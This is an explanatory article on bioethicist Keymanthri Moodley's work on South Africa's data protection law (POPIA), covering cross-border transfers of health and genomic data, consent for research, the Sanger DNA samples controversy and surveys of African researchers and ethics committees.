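# Keymanthri Moodley on POPIA, cross-border data transfer and health data governance

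## Moodley's work and the South African rules for sending health data abroad

Keymanthri Moodley is a physician and bioethicist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa who studies what happens to health data and biological samples when African researchers share them with partners abroad. Much of that work concerns the Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA), the country's general data protection statute. Foreign partners have good scientific reasons to want South African data, since southern African populations are genetically very diverse and findings from them may help patients anywhere. But sharing the data also raises concerns about what critics call parachute research. Staunton, Edgcumbe and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-border data sharing for research in Africa*, use the term for cases in which scientists collected samples and data in poorer countries without local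 oversight and sent them to richer countries for study.

Moodley trained as a doctor at the University of Natal's medical school, which was for black students under apartheid, and practised as a family physician before turning to applied ethics. By 2004 she had completed a doctorate in the field at Stellenbosch University. She founded Stellenbosch's Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, which in 2015 became the first World Health Organization collaborating centre in bioethics in Africa. In her inaugural lecture, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (2016), she thanks the Minister of Health for appointing her to the National Health Research Ethics Council (NHREC), which sets the standards that South African ethics committees apply. She also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work on HIV cure research and genomic biobanks. In a later NIH-funded project, her team studied data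 sharing in sub-Saharan Africa.

### What POPIA covers

Parliament passed POPIA in 2013, but most of its provisions took effect only on 1 July 2020, and organisations had until 1 July 2021 to comply. The Information Regulator, an independent authority, enforces the Act.

The Act protects personal information, which means information about an identifiable, living person (and in some cases a company), called the data subject. The responsible party decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the information. In research this is usually a university and may also be the individual researcher. A firm that only stores or analyses data on the university's behalf is an operator and has fewer duties. Processing covers nearly everything one can do with a record, from collecting it to destroying it, including sending it to a colleague. Because the person must be living, a dead participant's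 record is no longer that participant's personal information, although a genome may still reveal something about living relatives.

POPIA regulates health data more strictly than ordinary personal information. Section 26 forbids the processing of special personal information, which includes information about health, sex life, race or ethnic origin and biometrics, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. The Act defines biometrics to include DNA analysis, so the ban covers a genomic record with a diagnosis attached on at least two grounds.

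Researchers can get past the ban mainly by obtaining the data subject's consent or by relying on section 27(1)(d), which allows processing for research without consent. To use that section, they must show either that the research serves a public interest and requires the information, or that asking for consent appears impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Whichever they show, they must also provide "sufficient guarantees" that the processing will not harm individual privacy to a disproportionate extent.

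A researcher who escapes the ban also needs one of the general grounds in section 11, because special personal information is a subclass of personal information, as Gooden and Thaldar (2024) point out in *The proposed Code of Conduct for Research in South Africa*. In *South Africa's new standard material transfer agreement*, Thaldar, Botes and Nienaber (2020) thought consent was probably the only section 11 ground that fits health research. That looks too narrow, because section 11 also allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the responsible party, and a university could at least argue that its research qualifies.

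### Consent forms, ethics committees and transfer agreements

South African participants give consent for more than one purpose. The National Health Act requires their written consent to take part in a study, whatever ground the team uses for processing their data under POPIA. The national ethics guidelines in force when POPIA took effect, which Thaldar and colleagues set out, accepted three forms:

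- Specific consent (the guidelines called it narrow) covers a single stated use. The team may not store leftover material or share data, and any further use needs new consent.
- Tiered consent covers the first study and lets participants choose whether to allow storage, future use and sharing.
- Broad consent covers the current study, storage and possible future research whose exact nature nobody yet knows.

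The guidelines preferred broad consent and advised against blanket consent, which has no restrictions. But POPIA defines consent as a "voluntary, specific and informed expression of will", and lawyers disagree over whether broad consent can meet that definition.

A research ethics committee (REC) must approve a health study before it starts, and its main task is to protect the participants. In 2020, 46 RECs were registered with the NHREC, about two-thirds of them at universities. A study with REC approval must still comply with POPIA, and no REC can give the permission that POPIA reserves for the Information Regulator.

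A material transfer agreement (MTA) sets the terms for sending biological samples out of an institution, and a data transfer agreement (DTA) does the same for data. In July 2018 the Minister of Health gazetted a standard MTA and required institutions that share human biological material for health research or clinical trials to base their agreements on it. Thaldar and colleagues describe South Africa as the only country to impose such a form through national legislation. Foreign partners have to use it too. Samples also need an export permit from the Department of Health.

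The ministerial standard MTA covers samples and the data that travel with them, but not data sent alone. In that case, the two institutions have to write their own DTA. Thaldar and colleagues called this a gap in the law. They also objected that the MTA makes the REC a party to the contract, which in their view exceeds the committee's legal mandate and undermines its role as overseer. They judged the clause on data privacy not specific enough to help institutions share material and data under POPIA, and the clause on benefit sharing (returning some of the gains of research to those who made it possible) too vague to have much practical effect.

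### The transfer rules in order

POPIA's transfer rules don't apply to records that are no longer personal information. Section 6 excludes information that somebody has "de-identified to the extent that it cannot be re-identified again". To de-identify a record, a researcher must delete any information that identifies the person, could identify them by a reasonably foreseeable method, or could be linked by such a method to other information that identifies them. Deleting names may not be enough, because someone with a second dataset may be able to work out who a patient is from a rare diagnosis and a small home town.

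If the records are still personal information, section 72 forbids a responsible party in South Africa to transfer them to a third party in a foreign country unless one of five grounds applies:

1. The recipient is subject to a law, binding corporate rules or a binding agreement that gives adequate protection. It must uphold principles substantially similar to POPIA's own conditions for lawful processing, and it must restrict onward transfers to further countries in much the same way as section 72 does.
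2. The data subject consents to the transfer.
3. The transfer is necessary to perform a contract between the data subject and the responsible party, or for steps that the data subject requested before such a contract.
4. The transfer is necessary for a contract between the responsible party and a third party that is in the data subject's interest.
5. The transfer benefits the data subject, it is not reasonably practicable to ask for consent, and the data subject would probably have given it.

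Research is not one of the listed grounds for sending health data abroad, so a team that may lawfully use the data in South Africa under the research ground in section 27 still needs a separate ground to export them. According to Thaldar and colleagues, the Regulator can waive other conditions of the Act for researchers, but not the export provisions.

Section 57(1)(d) also requires the responsible party to get prior authorisation from the Regulator before it sends special personal information abroad, if the receiving country lacks "an adequate level of protection". The responsible party must notify the Regulator and may not send anything while it waits for a decision. The Regulator has four weeks to say whether it will investigate further, and an investigation may last at most another 13 weeks. If these limits pass without a decision, the responsible party may presume that the transfer is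 authorised. One authorisation covers repeated transfers as long as the processing does not change. Failure to notify is a criminal offence.

Under section 57(3), this step is not required in any sector where a POPIA code of conduct is in force. Such a code is a binding set of rules that the Regulator issues on its own initiative or when a body that sufficiently represents the sector applies for one.

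### A worked transfer: 5,000 genomic records

Suppose a university team in Cape Town holds genomic and clinical records of 5,000 participants, all of whom signed a broad consent form. The team replaces names and hospital numbers with codes, keeps the key that links the codes to people, and wants to send the coded files to a British university. The research ethics committee has approved the study. The standard material transfer agreement does not apply because no blood is being sent, so the two universities have drafted a data transfer agreement.

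The records are clearly not de-identified for the team itself, because it has the key. Whether they are personal information once the British university holds them is less clear, because POPIA doesn't settle whether it is enough that anyone can identify the participants or whether the holder must be able to. On the first reading, the files remain personal information wherever they go. On the second, the British university may be holding non-personal data. Gooden and Thaldar, who raise the question with a similar case, favour the second reading. They argue, drawing on earlier work by Thaldar, that POPIA lets researchers publish results in de-identified form while keeping the identifiable originals, so the same data must be able to be personal for one holder but not for another.

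That argument is reasonable for the recipient's duties but less convincing for the sender's. Section 72 binds the Cape Town team, which can still link every file to a named person when it sends the data. Some scholars also doubt that anyone can de-identify a genome at all. No South African court has ruled on the point, so a careful team would assume that POPIA applies and then turn to section 72.

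Most of the five grounds are easy to rule out. No contract between the participants and the university requires the transfer. Binding corporate rules work only within a group of companies or institutions under common control, and these are two separate universities. It would be hard to show that the DTA is a contract in the interest of the 5,000 people whose records are being transferred, or that the transfer benefits each of them, though genomic research may well help future patients. Consent is possible if the form told participants that their data would go abroad, but a general agreement to future research may not be specific enough. Staunton and colleagues, who compared the law of 12 African countries, found that consent and adequate protection were the most common grounds for transfers and concluded that consent is unsuitable for transferring large amounts of research data.

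This leaves the first ground, under which the team could rely on British data protection law, the DTA, or both. A signed DTA satisfies section 72 if its terms do two things. They must hold the British university to principles substantially similar to POPIA's eight conditions, which include limits on purpose, security safeguards and the participants' right of access. They must also control what happens if the university passes the files to others, such as a laboratory in a third country.

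A data transfer agreement (DTA) that satisfies section 72 may not satisfy section 57, because sources differ on what has to be adequate. Coetzee (2024), in *Cross-Border Data Flows and the Protection of Personal Information Act*, reads section 57(1)(d) as a test of the receiving country: if the country lacks adequate protection, the sender needs prior authorisation. A DTA would not remove that requirement, because a contract between two universities does not change the receiving country's law. The Information Regulator's *Guidance Note on Application for Prior Authorisation* (2024) instead tells the sender to assess whether the recipient is subject to a law, binding corporate rules or a binding agreement that gives adequate protection. This is the same test as in section 72, so a sound DTA would satisfy both sections.

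The Regulator's reading has some support. Section 57(1)(d) refers expressly to section 72, under which protection can come from an agreement as well as from a law. The provision would also still apply to a team that relied on consent alone and sent health data to a recipient under no adequate law or contract. But section 57 refers to a country that does not provide protection, and there is a practical reason to read it literally. A DTA binds only the recipient, so it cannot stop a foreign government from demanding the files. Coetzee recounts how the European Court of Justice dealt with this problem in the second case that Max Schrems brought over Facebook's transfers to the United States. The court upheld standard contract clauses but held that senders must still make sure that the destination country protects the data to a similar standard. Neither that judgment nor a guidance note binds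 South African courts, which had not yet ruled on cross-border transfers when Coetzee wrote.

The choice of reading may not matter much for a transfer to Britain, because British data protection law derives from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a South African court would probably find it adequate. The team still has to make that judgment itself, and it commits an offence if it should have notified the Regulator and did not. If the data went instead to The Gambia, which had no data protection statute when Staunton and colleagues completed their survey in September 2024, the same DTA would remove the need for prior authorisation on the Regulator's reading but not on Coetzee's.

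### The position in late 2026

South Africa appears to have no official list of adequate countries, though one would settle the matter for most transfers. Section 72 sets up no procedure for making such a list. Coetzee notes that the section covers only what Articles 44, 46, 47 and 49 of the GDPR cover. It has no equivalent of Article 45, under which the European Commission declares countries adequate. South African senders have to assess the foreign law or contract themselves.

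The Regulator issued rules on health data in 2026, but not for researchers. The Regulations relating to the Processing of Data Subjects' Health Information by Certain Responsible Parties took effect on 6 March, according to Fasken's *Health Data Under the Microscope* (2026). They fill in the details of two paragraphs of section 32, which Acts Online's *POPIA* (2026) gives as section 32(1)(b) and (f). These paragraphs deal with insurers, medical schemes, pension funds, employers and similar bodies. A university is an employer, so the regulations may govern its staff's sick notes, but not the genomes of its research participants. Even for the bodies concerned, the September 2025 draft proposed no new test for transfers. It let them rely on any of the existing grounds in section 72(1), according to Creamer Media's *Health and sex life information in the spotlight* (2025).

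A code of conduct for research came closer to changing things. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) began drafting one in 2020 and published versions for comment in 2021 and 2022. The 2022 draft would have given the Cape Town team a simple answer. As Gooden and Thaldar describe it, the draft treated the laws of all EU countries, and of all countries that the European Commission had declared adequate, as equivalent to POPIA. Britain was by then one of those countries. Gooden and Thaldar objected that this left South African decisions to the Commission. The third draft dropped the provision and said that an ASSAf committee would develop criteria for assessing adequacy, which they welcomed. This kept the decision in South Africa but took away the only ready-made list of countries that researchers had been offered.

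ASSAf submitted this third draft to the Regulator in April 2023. The Regulator published it for comment the following month but did not approve it. According to ASSAf (2024), the feedback mainly concerned procedure and representation, not the content of the code. By law, a body that applies for a code must sufficiently represent the sector that the code would bind. ASSAf then turned the text into a voluntary compliance framework, which its Council endorsed on 14 May 2025. Wits University (2025) reports that ASSAf released it the next day. ASSAf (2025) presented the framework as practical guidance for researchers and institutions, who must still comply with POPIA itself.

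The change of status matters because only a code that the Information Regulator has issued can remove the need for prior authorisation under section 57(3). ASSAf's *Draft Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describe the framework as "not a legally binding document". The Cape Town team could follow the framework in full and still have to decide whether to notify the Regulator. The Regulator could also write a research code on its own initiative, a power it has started to use elsewhere. In April 2026 it gave notice of a code on personal information at gated entrances.

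## Cases of disputed data use and what POPIA would have changed

One of Moodley's analyses of POPIA concerns DNA samples that her university had collected. In October 2019 *The Times* of London reported whistleblowers' allegations that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics laboratory near Cambridge in England, had used hundreds of African samples to develop commercial applications without the donors' consent. Some of the samples came from indigenous communities such as the Nama people of southern Africa, according to Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*. The alleged product was a gene chip, which tests a person's DNA for many known variants at once. Law in Action's *A Way to Monetize African People*, a blog post based on press reports, describes the chip as something Sanger staff planned to build, not a finished product.

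Stellenbosch had already served notice on Sanger in March 2019 to return the samples and data, and had instructed it to stop any commercial activity. The stated purpose of the collection was "population history and human evolution", according to a *Daily Mail* report cited in TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019). The University of KwaZulu-Natal opened its own investigation.

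The fullest account of the agreements is a conference poster from Stellenbosch's side, Malherbe and Harriman's *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*. They write that the samples left South Africa for an American university with export permits, ethics clearance and a material transfer agreement (MTA), which barred any transfer to a third party without Stellenbosch's written consent. The samples then moved to a second American university without that consent or a new MTA, and from there to Sanger without Stellenbosch's approval. Malherbe and Harriman blame the American partner for failing to uphold the MTA when a researcher left. They add that American law, unlike South African law, does not treat extracted DNA as human tissue, which may help explain why nobody stopped the move.

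Sanger denied wrongdoing. According to its statement, a barrister examined the whistleblowers' complaints in 2018 and found no wrongdoing. Sanger also consulted intellectual property lawyers, who later concluded that it had not breached any contract or infringed anyone else's intellectual property. Sanger acknowledged that one employee had made a "potential commercialisation proposal" but said it had not pursued the idea, sold any product or earned any revenue.

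Sanger's legal opinion and Stellenbosch's account of the transfers could both be correct. A contract binds only its parties, and Stellenbosch's MTA was apparently with the first American university, so Sanger could have kept to its own contracts while holding samples that, under Stellenbosch's MTA, should never have reached it. Malherbe and Harriman state as fact that Sanger used the material commercially, but they give no evidence that would refute Sanger's denial. They report that Sanger approached Stellenbosch about benefit sharing after the whistleblowers came forward. Stellenbosch refused because the donors had consented only to research.

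It is also unclear what Stellenbosch got back. In mid-October 2019 TimesLIVE reported that the university had recovered neither samples nor data. Research Professional News quoted a university statement that "all remaining" samples had been returned, to the best of its knowledge, and that the datasets were on their way.

If Malherbe and Harriman are right, Stellenbosch had a contract and ethics approval but lacked a way to track the samples and enforce the contract once the samples were abroad.

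### Moodley and Kleinsmidt's argument

Moodley first wrote about the case alone, in *Africa's genetic material is still being misused* (2020). She argued that South African legislation and research governance had failed to protect vulnerable participants, and called on researchers and research ethics committees to have transfer agreements in place before anyone shares samples or data. This is sound advice, but it would not have prevented the transfers that Malherbe and Harriman describe, because the first one had an agreement. She also favoured tiered consent and wanted community representatives on these committees to check whether consent forms explain commercialisation in language that participants understand.

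In August 2020, a month after most of POPIA took effect, Moodley and Kleinsmidt asked in *Allegations of misuse of African DNA in the UK* whether the Act would prevent a recurrence. POPIA does not apply to de-identified samples that nobody can re-identify, but Moodley and Kleinsmidt question whether genetic samples can ever be truly de-identified. If they cannot, removing the donors' names does not exempt a laboratory from the Act.

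Moodley and Kleinsmidt write that the participants had agreed to research but not to commercialisation by global research institutions, and that the South African researchers had not agreed to it either. They conclude that when a consent form offers broad consent, researchers should explicitly discuss commercialisation and benefit sharing with participants. They warn that mistrust impedes research and can damage relationships that South African researchers have built with local communities over years.

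The recommendation on consent would stand even if de-identification were reliable. People who agreed only to research have a grievance if someone sells a product made from their DNA, even if nobody can trace the product to them. POPIA protects identifiable individuals, so it would do little for a community whose members object to a product built from their combined data.

POPIA probably does not cover samples at all, which is a difficulty for the argument about scope. Thaldar and Townsend (2021), in *Exempting Health Research from the Consent Provisions of POPIA*, point out that the Act applies to information that someone has entered in a record. The genetic information in a tube of blood occurs there naturally, so it comes under the Act only once a laboratory extracts and saves it, for instance on a hard drive. ASSAf likewise advises researchers that POPIA does not directly apply to biological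 samples.

This limits what POPIA could have done in the Sanger case. If the Act had been in force, Stellenbosch would have needed a section 72 ground to export any personal information that travelled with the samples, but not to export the DNA itself. POPIA would probably not have applied to an American or British laboratory that then sequenced the DNA, because section 3 limits the Act to responsible parties that are domiciled in South Africa or use means there to process the information. If Stellenbosch had relied on a contract to satisfy section 72, the contract would have had to restrict onward transfers, as its MTA already did.

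POPIA would have helped in other ways. It treats reusing personal information for research as compatible with the original purpose only if the information is used solely for research, so a plan to sell a gene chip would not qualify. Participants could also have asked Stellenbosch which third parties had had access to their information. ASSAf advises that commercial use requires explicit consent and warns that offences under the Act carry fines of up to R10 million or up to ten years in prison. But these duties would have fallen mainly on Stellenbosch, which regarded itself as the wronged party.

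### Coded data without the key

The dispute over de-identification matters more when a South African university sequences the DNA itself and sends the data abroad. The example of the Cape Town team introduced one argument by Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, that coded data need not be personal information for a recipient without the key. Thaldar's other argument, in Thaldar's *Does data protection law in South Africa apply to pseudonymised data?* (2023), starts from the Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable method":

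1. POPIA excludes information that cannot be re-identified, but it does not specify who must be unable to re-identify it.
2. When South African courts decide whether someone caused harm negligently, they ask what a reasonable person in that party's position would have foreseen. Thaldar applies the same test to POPIA.
3. A reasonable person in the recipient's position, without the key, would have no foreseeable way to identify the participants. For the recipient, the data are therefore not personal information.
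4. The transfer rules exist to protect people once the recipient has their data. If the recipient cannot identify anyone, applying those rules protects nobody, so the sender need not follow them either.

The last step answers the objection that section 72 binds the sender, who still holds the key, but only if the data stay with someone who cannot identify the participants. Thaldar recognises part of this problem and gives the example of a recipient that once helped to collect the data and may still have identifying records. He advises senders to check the dataset's history, ask the recipient what other information it holds and preferably record the answer in the data transfer agreement. Those checks cover only the first recipient, and by Stellenbosch's account, its samples passed through two American universities before they reached Sanger. On Thaldar's reading, POPIA would not require the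 sender of properly coded data to restrict such onward transfers, and only a contract could restrict them.

Thaldar relied on a 2023 judgment of the EU's General Court, which the Court of Justice set aside in September 2025. The higher court still held that whether coded data are personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify people, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. But it also held that the sender's duty to tell people who will receive their data must be assessed from the sender's point of view at the time of collection, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains. The judgment therefore supports Thaldar's third step but seems to weaken the fourth, because the sender can have this duty even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. The judgment does not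 bind South African courts.

Thaldar is also closer to Moodley and Kleinsmidt on genomes than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that replacing names with codes does not take genetic data outside the Act if the data themselves can identify someone. Information about a single variant in a large group may be safe, but a whole genome, or even a selected part of one, may contain markers unique to one person. Researchers can reduce the detail, for example by recording only whether a marker is present, but this may remove information the study needs. Gooden and Thaldar also rejected an exception for genetic data in ASSAf's proposed research code as legally unsustainable. Moodley and Kleinsmidt's doubt therefore still applies to detailed genomic data despite Thaldar's argument, though not to every dataset derived from DNA.

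Official guidance does not settle the matter. ASSAf advises that POPIA still applies to coded data as long as indirect identifiers remain, and that researchers can rarely make genetic data anonymous. Elsewhere in the same document, it treats genomic data as identifiable only when someone links them to other personal information. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, the High Court in Pretoria considered POPIA's standard of de-identification in December 2025 in *Minister of Basic Education v Information Regulator*, a case from education rather than genomic research.

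South Africa's National Health Act has the same gap as POPIA. Under the Act, a health care provider normally needs permission from the patient, the hospital and its REC to use medical records for research. Swales (2022) notes in *The Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013* that the provider doesn't need these permissions if the record contains nothing about the patient's identity.

### Whether POPIA permits broad consent

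Moodley and Kleinsmidt's advice on consent forms assumes that researchers may still offer broad consent. Before POPIA took effect, Staunton, Adams and colleagues argued in *Safeguarding the future of genomic research in South Africa* (2019) that the Act, read in light of its purpose, permits broad consent to the processing of personal information for research. They did not address whether broad consent is ethical.

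Thaldar and Townsend reject this reading. POPIA requires consent to be "specific", and in their view a purposive reading cannot make that word mean "broad". They cite the Constitutional Court's rule that a purposive reading must remain faithful to the wording of a statute. They also compare POPIA with the GDPR, which likewise requires specific consent but has a recital, with no equivalent in POPIA, that relaxes the requirement for scientific research.

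The textual argument is the stronger one, particularly because section 13(1) adds a requirement beyond the definition of consent. Researchers must collect personal information for a specific, explicitly defined purpose. *Broad consent for biobank research in South Africa* (Maseme, Gardner and Mahomed, 2024) concludes that this section appears to prohibit the broad consent that the national ethics guidelines permit. Safia Mahomed had co-written the 2019 article that defended broad consent. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* (2024) also reads POPIA as requiring specific consent. It proposes dynamic consent, under which researchers keep in touch with participants and ask them about new uses as they arise.

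Moodley does not offer a detailed legal reading of her own in these papers. In her article on the Sanger case, she observed that strong privacy laws require specific consent, which makes it hard to see how researchers can lawfully obtain broad consent. ASSAf's more permissive guidance requires consent to be specific but also allows broad consent for future use, with safeguards such as REC approval of each new use. Michèle Ramsay, who chairs the ASSAf committee on POPIA, co-wrote the 2019 article.

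POPIA permits further research on stored data, but Thaldar and Townsend think it may do so only if the researchers first collected the data for a specific purpose. If they are right, an existing biobank built on broad consent might have to trace its donors and ask for consent again. A team that uses POPIA's research ground instead of consent avoids the dispute over the definition of consent, but it must still satisfy section 13.

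Thaldar and Townsend wanted to keep broad consent available by a different route, an exemption from the Information Regulator. The Regulator may exempt a responsible party from conditions of the Act if the public interest in the processing substantially outweighs the interference with privacy, and the Act counts research as a public interest. They proposed exempting all health research from the requirement of specific consent, provided that an REC approves the project and participants give specific, broad or tiered consent. They argued that the application should rest on human rights, not on the inconvenience of asking participants again, and should include evidence of what South African participants prefer. Moodley's surveys provide this kind of evidence.

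This proposal has a clear advantage over the permissive reading because researchers would not have to rely on a doubtful interpretation of the word "specific". But only the Regulator can grant an exemption, and ASSAf's voluntary framework cannot replace one.

The dispute over whether POPIA permits consent to unspecified future research matters greatly for biobanks, but it would not have decided the Sanger case. Even if POPIA permits such consent, the consent does not obviously cover a commercial product. Under either reading, a team would have reason to follow Moodley and Kleinsmidt's advice to raise commercial use with participants at the start.

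### An abortion survey run from Britain

In September 2020 Moodley criticised an online survey of practitioners' views on access to abortion by researchers at the University of Kent. The researchers had advertised it in *Medical Brief*, a newsletter that reaches about 46,000 health professionals in South Africa, and encouraged readers to share it on social media. Nobody had sent samples or datasets abroad for the study. In an editorial in the *South African Medical Journal*, Moodley reported that the lead researcher had confirmed in writing that the study had no South African collaborators and no local REC approval.

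South African rules already required local ethics approval. Moodley argued that local review mattered because a badly designed abortion study could stigmatise women and the staff who treat them, and its findings might be used to limit access to abortion. The national ethics council, the NHREC, should have investigated, but it had not been constituted since November 2019. Research Professional News' *Gaps in ethics rules could leave South Africa's population open to exploitation* reports that Moodley wanted the revised national guidelines to cover digital research.

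The survey lacked ethics review, and POPIA would have been a poor substitute. If the survey was anonymous, the Act may not have applied, according to ASSAf's guidance on questionnaires. Even if it collected names, section 72 would have been hard to apply, because respondents gave their answers directly to a foreign university and no South African institution exported them. A data transfer agreement would not have helped either, since there was no South African partner to sign one.

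Moodley called the survey a new form of "safari research", another name for parachute research. Her criticism is fair on the question of local approval. But one survey of professionals' opinions is weak evidence for her wider claim that electronic data collection has "opened the floodgates" to misuse. She also does not say whether a British ethics committee had reviewed the survey.

### Omicron and the cost of sharing early

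On 25 November 2021, South Africa's health minister and a team of scientists announced a new coronavirus variant, later named omicron. Scientists from South Africa and Botswana uploaded its sequences to GISAID, a database for influenza and coronavirus genomes. Many countries immediately banned travel from southern Africa. Moodley, Cengiz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa* that the region was punished for its openness. Tulio de Oliveira, who led the team credited with identifying the variant, is a co-author.

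They call the bans unscientific because omicron was already in other countries. The bans hurt tourism and delayed research. A laboratory in California could not send the University of Cape Town the reagents the university needed to study the variant. Vaccine makers used the shared sequences to update their products, and parts of Europe and North America were receiving the new vaccines by September 2022. The authors expected the countries that had first identified omicron to be among the last to get them. By October 2022, 75% of people in high-income countries had been fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 33% of South Africans.

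POPIA would not have prevented the dispute, because a viral sequence on its own describes the virus and not an identifiable patient, although the Act could cover clinical details attached to it. A lack of ethics review was not the cause either. GISAID's terms already served as a kind of agreement. They require users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them, and they forbid passing the data to anyone who has not accepted the same terms. Some scientists think these conditions slow research and prefer fully open databases.

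GISAID's terms protect scientific credit but include no guarantee of a share of the vaccines. A stronger contract could in principle add one, but no agreement between laboratories could stop governments from closing their borders. Moodley and colleagues recommend African representation on GISAID's board, formal credit for those who generate data, and travel restrictions only where no less restrictive measure would work. They also predict that memory of the bans will make people less willing to share data in later research. This is plausible, since local communities criticised the scientists for announcing the variant, but Moodley and colleagues do not measure the effect.

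## What participants, researchers and ethics committees told Moodley's team

Before Parliament passed POPIA, Moodley had begun asking South African research participants about their preferences. An early paper, *It's for a good cause, isn't it?* (van Schalkwyk, de Vries and Moodley, 2012), reported interviews with 20 people in a tuberculosis study in the Western Cape. A larger study of participants followed, and from 2022 the team also questioned researchers and research ethics committee (REC) members across sub-Saharan Africa.

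### Two hundred participants on storage, export and profit

For *It's my blood*, Moodley, Sibanda and colleagues (2014) questioned 200 people who were already taking part in research that collected biological samples. They did so from September 2011 to June 2012 at six research sites, with half the participants in the Western Cape and half in Gauteng. Only 12 of the 212 people approached declined. The participants' average age was 48, three-quarters were women, and most had been to high school but no further.

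One in five (41 people) said they had no choice about giving a sample. "They just said they have to take my blood," one recalled. All of them had formally consented to the original studies, so a signed form did not guarantee that the person felt free to refuse.

Few participants worried about their blood being stored. Some 155 were comfortable with it, often because they had no further use for the blood, while 24 wanted to know the reasons and give permission. Participants were almost equally divided on reuse, with 99 wanting researchers to contact them each time and the other half willing to let a research ethics committee (REC) decide. Interviewers explained what an REC does before asking the question. Moodley and colleagues suggest that participants trust the researchers they deal with more than a committee, and that teaching people about RECs might change this. They contrast their result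 with a Ugandan survey of 343 people, 95% of whom accepted reuse without new consent if a committee approved it. In a Nigerian study, as in South Africa, about half favoured broad consent.

The paper recommends tiered consent. Participants were evenly split, so any single rule would go against the wishes of about half of them, which is a good reason to offer a choice. But the team does not report asking people to compare tiered with broad consent. A tick-box form would also not satisfy the 99 who asked for new contact unless one box promised it, and researchers would then have to keep track of people for years.

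Of the 200 participants, 151 had no objection to export and 25 had strong objections (12.5%, though the paper gives 10%). In her 2020 article on the Sanger case, Moodley wrote that "many" participants had concerns about export, which overstates this result. Some people feared that other African countries would use their blood in rituals, while others did not want it to leave Africa. One ruled out Israel and another Zimbabwe. A single question about export on a consent form would miss such objections, because these people cared where their blood went.

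Seventy-nine participants would mind if researchers or their organisations made a profit. Of these, 34 wanted a share and 45 were very unhappy about it. A further 39 would accept profits if the research served a good cause. The 34 who wanted a share made up 17% of the whole sample, which is modest support for Moodley's later statement that participants were keen on benefit sharing. Some may have wanted other benefits, such as health care, but the reported question was about profit.

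The evidence on ownership is weaker. Moodley and colleagues infer that participants felt they owned their samples from phrases such as "my blood" and "my child's blood". But "my" does not always imply ownership, as in "my doctor", and the paper mentions no direct question about ownership. The team also thinks participants did not understand a standard clause in consent forms that rules out a share of royalties, but could not check this because it did not compare what people understood with the forms used at each site.

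The team could work only at sites where the lead investigator accepted its questions, and those investigators introduced the study to their own participants. The sample therefore excluded people who had refused to join research, and the percentages describe these 200 people, not South Africans in general. Still, it is informative that half of them did not want to leave later decisions to a committee, even though they were willing to take part in research and their own researchers had helped recruit them.

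### Surveys of committee members and researchers

Moodley co-authored *Exploring perspectives of research ethics committee members* (Cengiz, Kabanda and colleagues, 2023), which reports an online survey of REC members. The survey ran from April to July 2022 in English, French and Portuguese. The team invited 300 people, found through Stellenbosch's professional networks and by referral, and 140 people in 34 countries replied.

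| Question | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does your country have a law on research data protection? | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| Does your country restrict sending research data abroad? | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Does your institution have a policy on research data protection? | 69% | 19% | 13% |
| Does your institution restrict sending research data abroad? | 50% | 34% | 16% |

The team checked the answers to the first question against each country's actual law. Of the 107 people who gave a definite answer, 81 were right. Sixteen wrongly believed their country had such a law, and ten wrongly believed it had none. Counting those who were unsure, about 58% of the 140 knew whether their country had one.

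This matters because 74% of respondents said that their REC must review material transfer agreements and data transfer agreements (DTAs). Only 36% said that their institution had a separate DTA, and 24% said that it had a form combining the two. Two-thirds had some difficulty reviewing protocols that involve data sharing. It is unclear how many lacked training, because the paper gives 14% in its results and 32% in its discussion.

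According to Cengiz and colleagues, the South African respondents agreed with one another about cross-border transfers, perhaps because they knew of POPIA. But the paper wrongly states that data can leave South Africa or Kenya only if the data subjects consent and the sender shows the data commissioner that the recipient's jurisdiction has suitable safeguards. Consent is only one of the grounds in section 72 of POPIA, and not every transfer needs the Information Regulator's permission. An REC that followed the paper's account would demand consent for transfers that a sound DTA already makes lawful.

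Researchers answered a similar survey from June to September 2022. Kabanda, Cengiz and colleagues, again including Moodley, received 160 responses from 43 countries and published the results in *Data sharing and data governance in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023). They do not say how many people they invited, so the response rate can't be calculated, and they do not report how many researchers knew their country's data protection law.

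Of the respondents, 84% would put at least some of their data in a public repository without restrictions, but only 55% would put all of it there. If access had privacy and ethical conditions, 88% would make data available. Nearly all (94%) wanted others to cite their data, and 87% would exchange data for co-authorship. However, 54% did not want to exchange their data for commercial purposes, even for a share of the profits.

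Their own practice was less strict than these conditions suggest. About 39% shared most of their data informally, by email or through services such as Dropbox. When asked an open question about protecting shared data, most said they took no particular steps.

The most common reason for not making data available electronically, given by 42%, was that no framework made sharing mandatory. Kabanda and colleagues treat this as a general lack of governance and argue that data protection policies would encourage sharing. But a data protection law would help only researchers who fear misuse, not those who don't share because nobody requires them to. The paper also recommends standard DTA templates to speed up agreements, since DTAs vary between projects and countries. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure how long agreements took.

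*Experiences of Health Research Data Sharing Among Researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Sukums, Ngowi and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside Moodley's team, reports what people had actually shared. It also had 160 respondents, surveyed from September to December 2021 through three German-funded research networks. About 64% had shared datasets, most often with colleagues at their own institution. This is lower than the 84% who told Kabanda's team they were willing to share some data, but the two groups are hard to compare because four-fifths of the 2025 paper's respondents lived in East Africa and almost a fifth were data managers or IT staff.

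Of 61 respondents who reported on data-sharing agreements, 47 had one with partners in their own network and only 12 had one with a third party. Some of the others may have had no third party to share with. But Stellenbosch says the problem in the Sanger case arose when its samples passed to institutions with which it had no agreement.

### Twenty committee members on transfer agreements

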